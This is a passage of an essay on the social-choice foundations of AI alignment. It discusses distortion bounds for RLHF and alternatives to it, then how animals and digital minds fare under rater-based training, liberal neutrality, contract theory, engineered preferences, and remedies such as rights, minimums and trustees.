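In the 60/40 example, training picks an answer with an average gain of 0.6 when 1.2 was available. Gölz and colleagues call the ratio between the two the distortion, which here is 2. They define the distortion of a training method as the worst ratio it can produce for any population of raters. Utilities run from 0 to 1 for each rater, and a number *β* measures how reliably raters choose what they prefer. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

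(*β*/2) × (1 + e^−*β*) / (1 − e^−*β*)

The worst case gets worse as raters become more reliable, because it is harder to tell from their choices how much they care. When *β* is 1, a rater with the largest possible stake picks her favourite 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08. When *β* is 5, she picks it 99% of the time and the limit is 2.5. When *β* is 10, the limit is 5.

The proof uses a small group with a strong preference. Suppose *β* is 5, and 20% of raters value one answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every answer then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so the data don't show that the minority's answer has an average value of 0.2 while the others average 0.08.

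RLHF can do worse than this limit. With high *β*, its distortion can be about twice as large even if nothing restricts how far the chatbot may change. With the usual restriction, the distortion can grow exponentially with *β*, and the majority may then lose out. Suppose again that *β* is 5, and that 97% of raters value answer *c* at 1, *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0, while the other 3% value only *b*, at 1. Suppose also that nearly all comparisons are against *c*. Both *a* and *b* usually lose to *c*, but *b* wins slightly more often (3.6% of the time against 3.2%) because of the 3% who value it, so it gets a higher score than *a*. If the original model almost never produces *c* and training can't move it far enough to change that, it learns to give *b*, which has an average value of 0.03, instead of *a*, which has an average value of 0.19.

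An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that it always achieves the best possible guarantee. In the cycle of barn, pasture and server plans, it would choose each plan a third of the time. In the 60/40 example, it still doesn't help the minority, because A beats every mixture that contains B.

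A method can also meet a guarantee about the average while serving one group badly. Chatbots with user accounts can avoid this by giving different people different answers. In the 60/40 example, giving each group its favourite yields an average of 1.8, more than any single answer could. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) provide a method that extends the best possible guarantee to every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

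The method favours groups that someone has listed and that the system can recognise from account information. It also favours large groups, because the bound on a group's error depends on how many of its members give feedback. Achieving the same guarantee for a group with 1% of users takes about ten times as many raters overall as for a group with 10%.

### Duplicate answers

The Borda count also makes RLHF sensitive to copies. Earlier, a slightly worse copy of the pasture plan made that plan win. If raters can't tell the copy from the original, duplicating an answer instead helps the answers that tend to beat it. Suppose raters are split equally between the rankings of people, hens and the digital mind. Without a copy, each plan has an average win rate of 50%. With a copy of pasture, barn rises to 56%, server falls to 44% and pasture stays at 50%, because barn usually beats pasture and now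 has two versions of it to beat.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard RLHF isn't robust to near-duplicate answers and propose a fix. Their method places all possible answers in a space where similar answers lie close together, and weights each answer in the data by the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two near-copies split roughly the weight that one would have had alone, so adding the second changes little.

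They illustrated this with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, the standard method scored descriptions of romance highest, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, it scored descriptions of art highest. The weighted method gave about the same scores both times. Procaccia and his co-authors say the example shows that near-duplicates can cause problems but doesn't show how often they do. The raters were simulated, and ordinary answers to the prompt might not divide so neatly by topic.

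Chatbots write most of the answers that raters compare, and they tend to repeat themselves, so their habits can affect the result without anyone intending it. The weighting reduces that influence, but it depends on how similarity is measured. For example, two recipes that differ only in whether the eggs come from caged hens would count as near-copies, although the difference matters a great deal to the hens.

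### Parties that don't rate

Hens don't rate AI responses, so RLHF reflects their interests only if raters consider them. Distortion also leaves hens out, since it measures the average utility of the people who rate. A method could therefore achieve a perfect distortion of 1 while recommending that hens be kept in the most crowded barn available.

Comparisons can also discard much of people's concern for the hens. In the earlier example, the barn plan gives people 9 and the hens 2, while the pasture plan gives people 6 and the hens 4. Suppose 70% of raters don't care about the hens, and 30% care about a gain for the hens six times as much as an equal gain for themselves. The majority then prefers barn by 3 units, and the minority prefers pasture by 9. Pasture is better by 0.6 on average across raters, even though this average counts the hens only through raters' concern for them. But if raters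 reliably choose the plan they prefer, barn wins the comparisons by 70% to 30%. Animals lose in this way whenever a minority cares about them intensely and the majority hardly at all.

Personalised answers could make this worse. If each group gets the answer it prefers, the 70% get advice that suits the barn plan, and the other raters no longer have any influence over that advice. Personalisation is reasonable for coffee, where one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else, but advice on keeping hens affects the hens no matter who asked for it.

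Conitzer and colleagues mention animals only in a footnote, where they say that animals and small children might need dedicated representatives. Adding a representative to the pool of raters wouldn't achieve much by itself. If one rater in ten spoke for the hens and the rest divided as before, the barn plan would still win by 63% to 37%.

In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model compares answers using a list of principles that people have written, and its judgements replace some of the human ones. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that such principles could act as voters. A principle against cruelty to animals would then count in every comparison, even if no rater had thought about hens. Whoever writes the list would decide whether to include that principle and how much weight to give it. The model gains no standing by applying the principles, because it is judging by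 standards that people gave it. If such a model did have welfare, RLHF would leave it out too, unless a rater considered it or a principle covered it.

### How models treat animals

Kanepajs and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Say About Animals?*, built AnimalHarmBench, a test with 1,850 questions taken from the titles of Reddit posts and 2,500 that combine 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Some of the 2,500 ask how much one should pay to prevent harm to an animal. Language models judged whether each answer was likely to increase or reduce harm, and the researchers corrected for the judges' tendency to favour their own answers. The results differed significantly between models and between kinds of animal.

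In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues tested whether models discriminate by species. The models reliably recognised speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. When asked to write texts justifying harm to animals, they often complied for farmed animals and refused for others. When they had to choose between saving one human and several animals, they chose the human more often than people did. But they tended to save an animal described as more mentally capable than the human, which suggests they may have weighed mental capacity more than species.

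These tests covered models available in 2025 and don't show which stage of training produced the pattern. It could also come from the human writing the models learned from, in which people eat chickens and keep dogs as pets. But the difference between farmed and other animals is what one would expect if animals count only through human attitudes, and hens are among those it disadvantages.

### Should human raters remain the basis?

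Leaving animals out is hard to defend as a way for developers to stay neutral about what a hen is worth. Raters need instructions about what makes an answer harmful, and instructions that mention only harm to people exclude hens as surely as an explicit rule would. A chatbot is also not neutral if it will justify cruelty to a hen but not to a dog.

Developers still have good reasons to rely on human raters. Raters can explain their judgements, object to the result and stop using the product. A company that gave hens extra weight would have to decide how much, and the available estimates are very uncertain. Users who learned that a chatbot's advice reflected the company's own view of animals might trust it less. Even Moret's proposal would rely on humans to model the hen.

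These are reasons to have humans do the judging, but they leave open what humans should judge. Developers already tell raters which criteria to apply, such as helpfulness or lack of bias. They could ask which answer is better for everyone it affects, including animals, instead of which one the rater would prefer to receive. The French survey on animal suffering suggests that many people might accept that. But raters would also need some knowledge of the animals. Someone comparing two plans for a henhouse sees only the text, and has to know something about hens to tell which plan would hurt them.

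## Is a neutral procedure the right aim?

A company that tells its raters to consider hens takes a side on a question that divides its users. Many liberal philosophers think that governments, at least, should be neutral between conceptions of the good, meaning people's views of what makes a life worthwhile. Every rule in the earlier sections helps some parties more than others, so neutrality of effect looks unattainable. Most of these philosophers agree that it is, and defend a different kind of neutrality.

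### Neutral reasons and unequal effects

Gerald Gaus remarks in *Liberal Neutrality* that most of his fellow philosophers know whether they are for or against neutrality but are confused about what it is. One influential version is neutrality of justification. Patten's 2012 article, also titled *Liberal Neutrality*, says a state violates it when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception of the good. Suppose a city closes a road on Sundays to prevent accidents, and this makes it harder for members of one church to attend. The effects are unequal, but the policy is neutral in this sense because the city's reason doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the church.

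Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, argues that laws cannot feasibly be neutral in their effects, since liberal freedoms themselves lead many people to leave traditional religions. He thinks a law can still be legitimate if it serves interests that all citizens share. In the seventeenth century John Locke counted life, liberty, health and possessions among these "civil interests". Freeman, following Rawls, adds diverse opportunities and an adequate social minimum. *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012) goes further and treats a law as neutral whenever the state can justify it publicly, whatever its effects. Steven Wall, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, objects that defenders of neutrality dismiss neutrality of effect too quickly.

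The philosopher Charles Larmore bases neutrality of justification on respect for persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he thinks persons are distinctive because they can think and act on reasons, and that respecting them means insisting that coercive principles be as justifiable to them as to us. He criticises John Stuart Mill on this basis. According to Gaus's *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, Larmore thinks Mill's principles were neutral between ways of life, but that Mill defended them by appealing to the value of individuality, which a reasonable person could reject.

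This kind of neutrality also helps explain why Rawls compared primary goods rather than welfare. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, describe his view that society should not compare people's success by any measure that relies on a conception of the good. A planner who follows Rawls need not judge whether people or hens have better lives, but Rawls's list of primary goods includes income and positions of office, which are useless to hens.

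Neutral reasons can also support policies that hardly look neutral. In Patten's example, legislators establish the majority's religion because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority, and they take no view on whether the religion is true. Similarly, to keep the peace, a government might give people the best land without judging that people matter more than hens. Since hens pose no threat of unrest, a policy of keeping the peace will nearly always favour people.

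Patten instead proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally. In 1973, Thomas Nagel objected that Rawls's supposedly neutral starting point presupposes an individualistic ideal, on which the best life is the unimpeded pursuit of one's own path. Patten avoids this objection by treating neutrality as a "downstream" value. He derives it from a value he acknowledges isn't neutral, a fair opportunity for each person to determine her own life, and he allows other important values to outweigh neutrality. This seems the most defensible version of neutrality, because its supporters state their assumptions openly.

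Perfectionists, who think a state may promote good ways of living, question whether respect requires neutrality. They argue that a state can respect a farmer's ability to reason and still treat his opinion of hens as worse than others, since he could change his mind if he heard a good argument. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replies that people's doctrines are so deeply part of their search for meaning that when a government denigrates the doctrines, it treats the people who hold them as less worthy. Her reply is stronger when applied to a religion than to a view about how much space a hen needs.

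### Different reasons for the same rule

Justifying a rule to everyone is harder when the parties share few values. Rawls and other consensus theorists look for reasons that all the parties can share. Convergence theorists think each party needs only a good reason of its own. For example, people might accept a limit on draining a reservoir because they drink from it, while a digital mind might accept it because its servers need the water for cooling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* sets out this distinction. Gaus and Kevin Vallier are prominent defenders of convergence, which *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* describes as a minority position.

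In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gaus counts a rule as eligible only if every member of the public would rather live under it than have no rule on the matter. All three plans in the running case pass a similar test, since each gives every party more than it would get without an agreement, so the test can't be used to pick one of them. If people could get 7 without an agreement instead of 4, only the barn plan would pass. A party's strong outside position can therefore leave its favourite as the only eligible rule, much as it helps that party in bargaining.

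In *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World* (2016), Ryan Muldoon argues that people with different perspectives may not even describe their options in the same terms, so they can't all reason from one shared viewpoint. He proposes that they bargain, treat the result as provisional, and look for gains from their differences. For example, people may see a field as a building plot while the digital mind sees it as a site for solar panels. If they put up the panels, hens can shelter underneath, but somebody other than the hens would have to think of this and ask for it.

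Disagreement about the test itself is also a problem for convergence. Billingham argues in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* that defenders of convergence must either impose laws in a way that conflicts with their own reasons for the view, or accept that few laws, if any, are justified. Having few justified laws might suit people who already control what they need, but it would do nothing to free caged hens.

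Gaus's starting point adds to the difficulty. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* summarises him as arguing that coercing moral persons without justification is wrong, and that the use of political power always involves coercion. A law against cages coerces farmers, so the state owes them a justification. A cage coerces a hen much more literally, but she isn't a moral person in Gaus's sense, so nobody owes her a justification. A defender of hens can reply that property law also coerces people who want to open the cages, and can demand a justification for that law. This argument could help the hens, but only while somebody wants to free them.

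### Parties who can't make a contract

These theories all address justifications to beings who can weigh reasons. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum argues that this is a general fault of social contract theories, which merge the question of who designs the principles of justice with that of whom the principles are for. The designers are adults of roughly equal power who expect to benefit from cooperating, and the principles protect the same group. Animals and people with severe mental disabilities depend on the designers' charity. Rawls accepted duties of compassion towards animals but placed them outside his theory of justice.

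Freeman's account shows how this happens even when no one bargains from strength. He contrasts a Hobbesian contract, in which people with conflicting private interests strike a bargain, with a liberal one, in which people accept terms based on the interests they share as free and equal citizens. Such citizens can form and pursue a view of their own good, and they can comply with requirements of justice. A hen has at best a little of the first capacity and none of the second, so she has no claim to the social minimum that Freeman counts among citizens' shared interests.

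Rough equality of power can also fail because the other party is stronger than people. Bostrom and Shulman point out that contractarian views may give extra weight to AIs that could greatly help or harm people in ways people can't control. So the assumption that leaves out the hens could give a powerful digital mind more than an equal say.

A neutral procedure can't easily settle who belongs to the public. In 1858, Stephen Douglas argued against Abraham Lincoln that national policy should take no side on whether slavery was wrong. Michael Sandel raised a version of the problem in his review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, asking how a liberal who sets controversial moral views aside can reject Douglas's position. Rawls can answer that his theory begins from the idea that all persons are free and equal. But that idea is itself a moral view about who counts, and it doesn't cover animals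 such as hens.

The best reply to Nussbaum is to appoint trustees. Rawls imagined people choosing principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their place in society. Mark Rowlands argues that the veil should also hide the chooser's species. T. M. Scanlon, whose contract theory has no veil, considered letting trustees object to principles on behalf of beings that can't reason. Either approach allows the principles to protect beings other than their designers, which answers the objection as Nussbaum first states it. It also gives up the idea that justice is a deal for mutual advantage, because a trustee can secure things for a hen even if she gives nothing in return.

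The trustee still needs most of the inputs that the other rules need. Suppose she has an equal chance of being the people, the hens or the digital mind. She picks the server plan if she maximizes her average welfare, which gives the same choice as the sum rule, and the pasture plan if she guards against the worst outcome, as the minimum rule does. Now suppose she could be any one of 1,000 people, 3,000 hens and one digital mind, and the table's numbers are each individual's welfare. Her average is then highest under the pasture plan, at 4.5, because she will probably be a hen. Somebody must also decide which beings she might turn out to be, including whether ants are among them, because the veil only makes her impartial between the beings already included.

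### Contented hens and willing servants

Trustees are easiest to defend when a party can't say what it wants. But some philosophers think that even when a party clearly says it is satisfied, this can be a poor guide to how it should be treated. In the fable, a fox decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Jon Elster asked in *Sour Grapes* (1983) why satisfying people's wants should be the test of justice if those wants have already shrunk to fit what they can get.

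Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows were an especially deprived group. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a labourer in an Indian brick kiln who earned less than the men and had no chance of promotion, but didn't seem to think anything was wrong. A planner who relied on such answers would direct help away from people who had stopped hoping for it.

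Breeding can do the same to animals, and it can distort the results of other rules as well as the minimum rule. If breeders produced hens that rated life in the barn at 6 instead of 2, the barn plan would have the highest sum, minimum and product. The hens would also score higher than hens did under the pasture plan before the breeding. On the view that welfare consists in getting what one wants, the breeders have benefited the hens. The philosopher Paul Thompson discusses a similar real case, a strain of hens that are born blind and seem to cope better with crowding than sighted hens do. Many people find it repugnant to solve the problem of crowding in this way, even if the blind hens suffer less.

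Lower expectations can sometimes help a party. If the hens minded cages less and rated the outcome without an agreement at 1.5 instead of 1, the product rule would switch from the barn plan to the pasture plan. Like the trumpeter who could put up with the din, they would have less to lose if talks broke down. The result is the same whether the cages improve or the hens merely get used to them.

A developer could go further and build an AI that wants to serve. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without it, but that consent can't reliably protect AIs, even those as intelligent as a human adult. Someone could engineer the consent, or the market could select for minds that give it. Suppose one digital mind in 1,000 is willing to work without rest, and employers make a million copies of it. In a survey, 99.9% of digital workers would then say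 they were happy with their conditions, although nobody had changed any mind's preferences.

Bostrom and Shulman don't conclude that designing an AI's motives is generally wrong. They think any mind people create should be likely to approve of having been created, but that people should not create a mind likely to be miserable even if it would approve. They also prefer new minds whose wishes don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population, which would make agreement easier but also help whoever is there first. Suppose people build a digital mind that shares their tastes and rates the plans 9, 6 and 5, as they do. Its ratings in effect give people a second vote. The sums become 20 for barn, 16 for pasture and 13 for server, so the barn plan replaces the server plan.

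Distorted preferences are harder to identify in a hen bred for the barn or an AI built to serve than in Elster's fox, which decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. One can test the fox by lowering the vine and seeing whether it changes its mind. The hen and the AI may have no earlier or suppressed preference to recover, so judging whether something has gone wrong requires a view of what is good for them, apart from what they want.

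One objection to such views is that powerful people could misuse them. If people may dismiss a digital mind's contentment because it was engineered, they may dismiss its wish for more electricity for the same reason. Parents and schools shape human preferences too, and most adults would resent having theirs set aside on those grounds. Nussbaum's answer is to guarantee opportunities without requiring anyone to use them, so that a person with enough food is free to fast. This could mean leaving a door to a field open for hens, or guaranteeing a digital mind the energy to run even if it stops doing work.

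One could also treat refusals and consent differently. A digital mind's refusal of a task would be final, but if it agreed, an outsider would check how it was faring. This protects it from overwork with less risk of overriding its complaints. The check doesn't help when an AI never wants to stop and there is no agreement on what would count as its faring badly. Its own reports are weak evidence, for the reasons given earlier, and people who profit from its work will be tempted to believe the positive ones.

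### Changing the values before counting them

Baum's 2024 paper treats engineered preferences as one case of manipulation, which it defines as any action that changes a society's aggregate values in a way that suits whoever carries it out. A manipulator can change who counts, what they value or how a system combines their values. The system's designers might ask loaded questions or draw district boundaries to suit themselves, while outsiders might force a rival group to assimilate.

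Baum's starkest example is murder. If an AI follows the combined values of everyone alive, someone can make it follow his own ethics by killing the people who disagree. Baum imagines one country that spends its money on AI and another that spends it on weapons. The first builds a powerful AI that will serve all living humans, and the second kills everyone in the first. The AI, working as designed, then follows the attackers' values.

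Past killings affect any count of people's present values. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples tend to value non-humans and future generations more than other populations do, and that many more Indigenous people would be alive today without genocide. An AI that simply counts present values would therefore give animals less weight because of violence in which they had no part.

Not every change of this kind is bad. Teaching ethics also changes what people value, and women's suffrage changed who counted. Baum suggests judging a manipulation by the society's existing laws, by whether it improves the rules on who counts and how, or by an ethical theory that doesn't depend on a vote. The second criterion can give strange results. If all living adults have standing, killing some of them still leaves everyone with standing counted, so the killing is neutral by that criterion alone. Baum therefore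 thinks AI ethics should not rely on social choice alone. Asking the parties to vote on which manipulations to allow wouldn't help, because the million willing workers would probably approve of how employers had produced them.

His paper also exposes a weakness in neutrality of justification. Designers can search all the ethically defensible rules for the one that gives them the result they want, then adopt it with a respectable public argument, which may be neutral even though their motive was not. Philosophers often examine public reasons because officials' aims are hard to see, but examining those reasons does not detect this kind of choice.

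Baum suggests a hybrid in which an AI mainly maximises experienced welfare, and follows the aggregate of society's values when this doesn't reduce welfare by much. Manipulators would then gain less by changing opinions. He admits that they could manipulate a welfare standard too, by altering how much a being can feel. In the running case, the digital mind's owners would have a reason to turn it into a super-beneficiary. He also notes that if artificial minds are easy to attack, this may be a reason to deny them standing. That would protect the count, but the minds could lose their standing because somebody else might tamper with them.

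### Membership instead of weight

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that animals need a political position as well as protection from harm. They would treat wild animals as sovereign communities with their own territory, and animals such as city pigeons as residents without full citizenship. They would make domesticated animals citizens, because humans brought them into society and bred them to depend on it. They reject the view that people should let domesticated species die out, and they think people might use some eggs from hens that had good lives.

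They borrow the idea of dependent agency from work on disability. A person with a severe mental disability may be able to express preferences with the help of people who know her well, and hens too can show what they like to someone who pays attention. Giving hens a weight in the sum, however large, only affects the choice among plans already on the list. A representative could add a plan for them, such as a fourth one that puts solar panels over the pasture. If it gave people 6, the hens 5 and the digital mind 8, all three rules would choose it over the existing plans.

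The argument from dependence seems to cover digital minds as well, because people would have made them and would control the power they run on. If making a being dependent creates a duty to include it, a company that builds such a mind takes on that duty.

The obvious difficulty is deciding who appoints and checks the representatives. An agriculture ministry might choose someone friendly to farmers. An animal charity might choose someone who thinks no one should keep hens, and the hens couldn't say whether they agreed. Elections would leave the choice to humans. From 1992, a lawyer in the Swiss canton of Zurich represented animals in cruelty cases. In 2010, about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require such a lawyer in every canton. Zurich's own post ended that year, and the animals, unlike citizens who lose a representative, couldn't campaign for another.

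People have similar doubts about human guardians, but few conclude that young children should have nobody to speak for them. Some checks also don't rely on the represented party being able to complain. An independent body could publish how many hens break bones or die early, and whether they go outside when the door is open. For digital minds, Bostrom and Shulman suggest something like child protection services. They describe an inspector, itself a digital mind, that would examine private computers, report any crime and then discard its memories. Its code could be public, so every party could verify how it worked. Both checks leave open who should set the inspectors' standards.

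### Minimums, rights and trustees

These critics suggest a guaranteed minimum, rights that no sum can override, and independent trustees. Each of these remedies depends on a value judgement that a fair procedure can't supply.

The effect of a minimum depends on where somebody sets it. In the running case, a minimum of 2 for the hens excludes none of the plans, a minimum of 3 excludes the barn plan, and a minimum of 4 leaves only the pasture plan. An advantage of a minimum is that nobody needs to compare hens with people to set it. Nussbaum would judge each animal by what a flourishing life is for its species, so the minimum for hens could be enough room to spread their wings and scratch the ground. But a digital mind has no species norm, because its designer decides what is normal for it.

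Minimums can also require a lot of resources. As with a basic income, copying can exhaust the supply. If each digital mind is entitled to 0.01% of the energy, 10,000 copies use all of it. Harsanyi objected to giving the worst off absolute priority and thought doing so might cause a civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues answer that economists have applied such priority to taxation without extreme results, because incentives protect the wealthy. People or a digital mind might have similar protection if their work supplied the hens' minimum, but that depends on their power to withhold their work.

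Rights rule out certain treatment however much others would gain. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, wrote that each person has "an inviolability founded on justice" that even the welfare of society can't override. Extending this to hens requires judging that some of their interests, such as being able to turn around, are important enough to protect however many eggs would be cheaper without that protection. Nozick considered a different position, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", under which people have rights but animals' interests only count toward a total. A right can also improve a party's bargaining position, as a law on cages would improve the hens'.

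But rights can conflict with the Pareto condition, as Sen proved in 1970. In his example, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each man has the right to decide whether he reads it, then nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it, and the lewd man reading it ranks above nobody reading it. Yet both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so the Pareto condition ranks the prude reading it above the lewd man reading it, which makes the ranking circular.

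One possible solution is to let people waive their rights by agreement. But a developer can build an AI that waives everything, which brings back the problem of consent. A right that the AI can't waive protects it from the developer, but also overrides the wishes of an AI that sincerely wants to work and is doing well. The choice depends on whether one thinks exploitation or paternalism is the worse mistake.

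Trustees can adapt to new facts, which fixed rights and minimums can't do easily. But they need a standard to follow. Under guardianship law, a guardian may act on the ward's best interests or on what the ward would have chosen. For an AI built to serve, these standards may lead to opposite decisions, and for a hen the second probably means little. Somebody must also decide whether a trustee can only argue, can vote, or can block a plan. The other parties may ignore a trustee who can only argue, while one who can block any plan has more power than any single voter under majority rule.

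The remedies can support one another. A minimum limits the harm a bad trustee can do, and a trustee can notice when breeders have made the minimum obsolete. But anyone who adopts these remedies has already decided that hens or digital minds matter in their own right, and people who disagree will rightly say that this isn't neutral towards them. On Patten's view, neutrality doesn't extend to a conception of the good that denies other people a fair opportunity to determine their own lives, because that opportunity is what justifies neutrality. One could treat freedom from severe suffering similarly and protect it before applying any neutral rule. The parties could then use such a rule to settle whatever the protection leaves open, such as whether spare electricity should heat flats or run servers.
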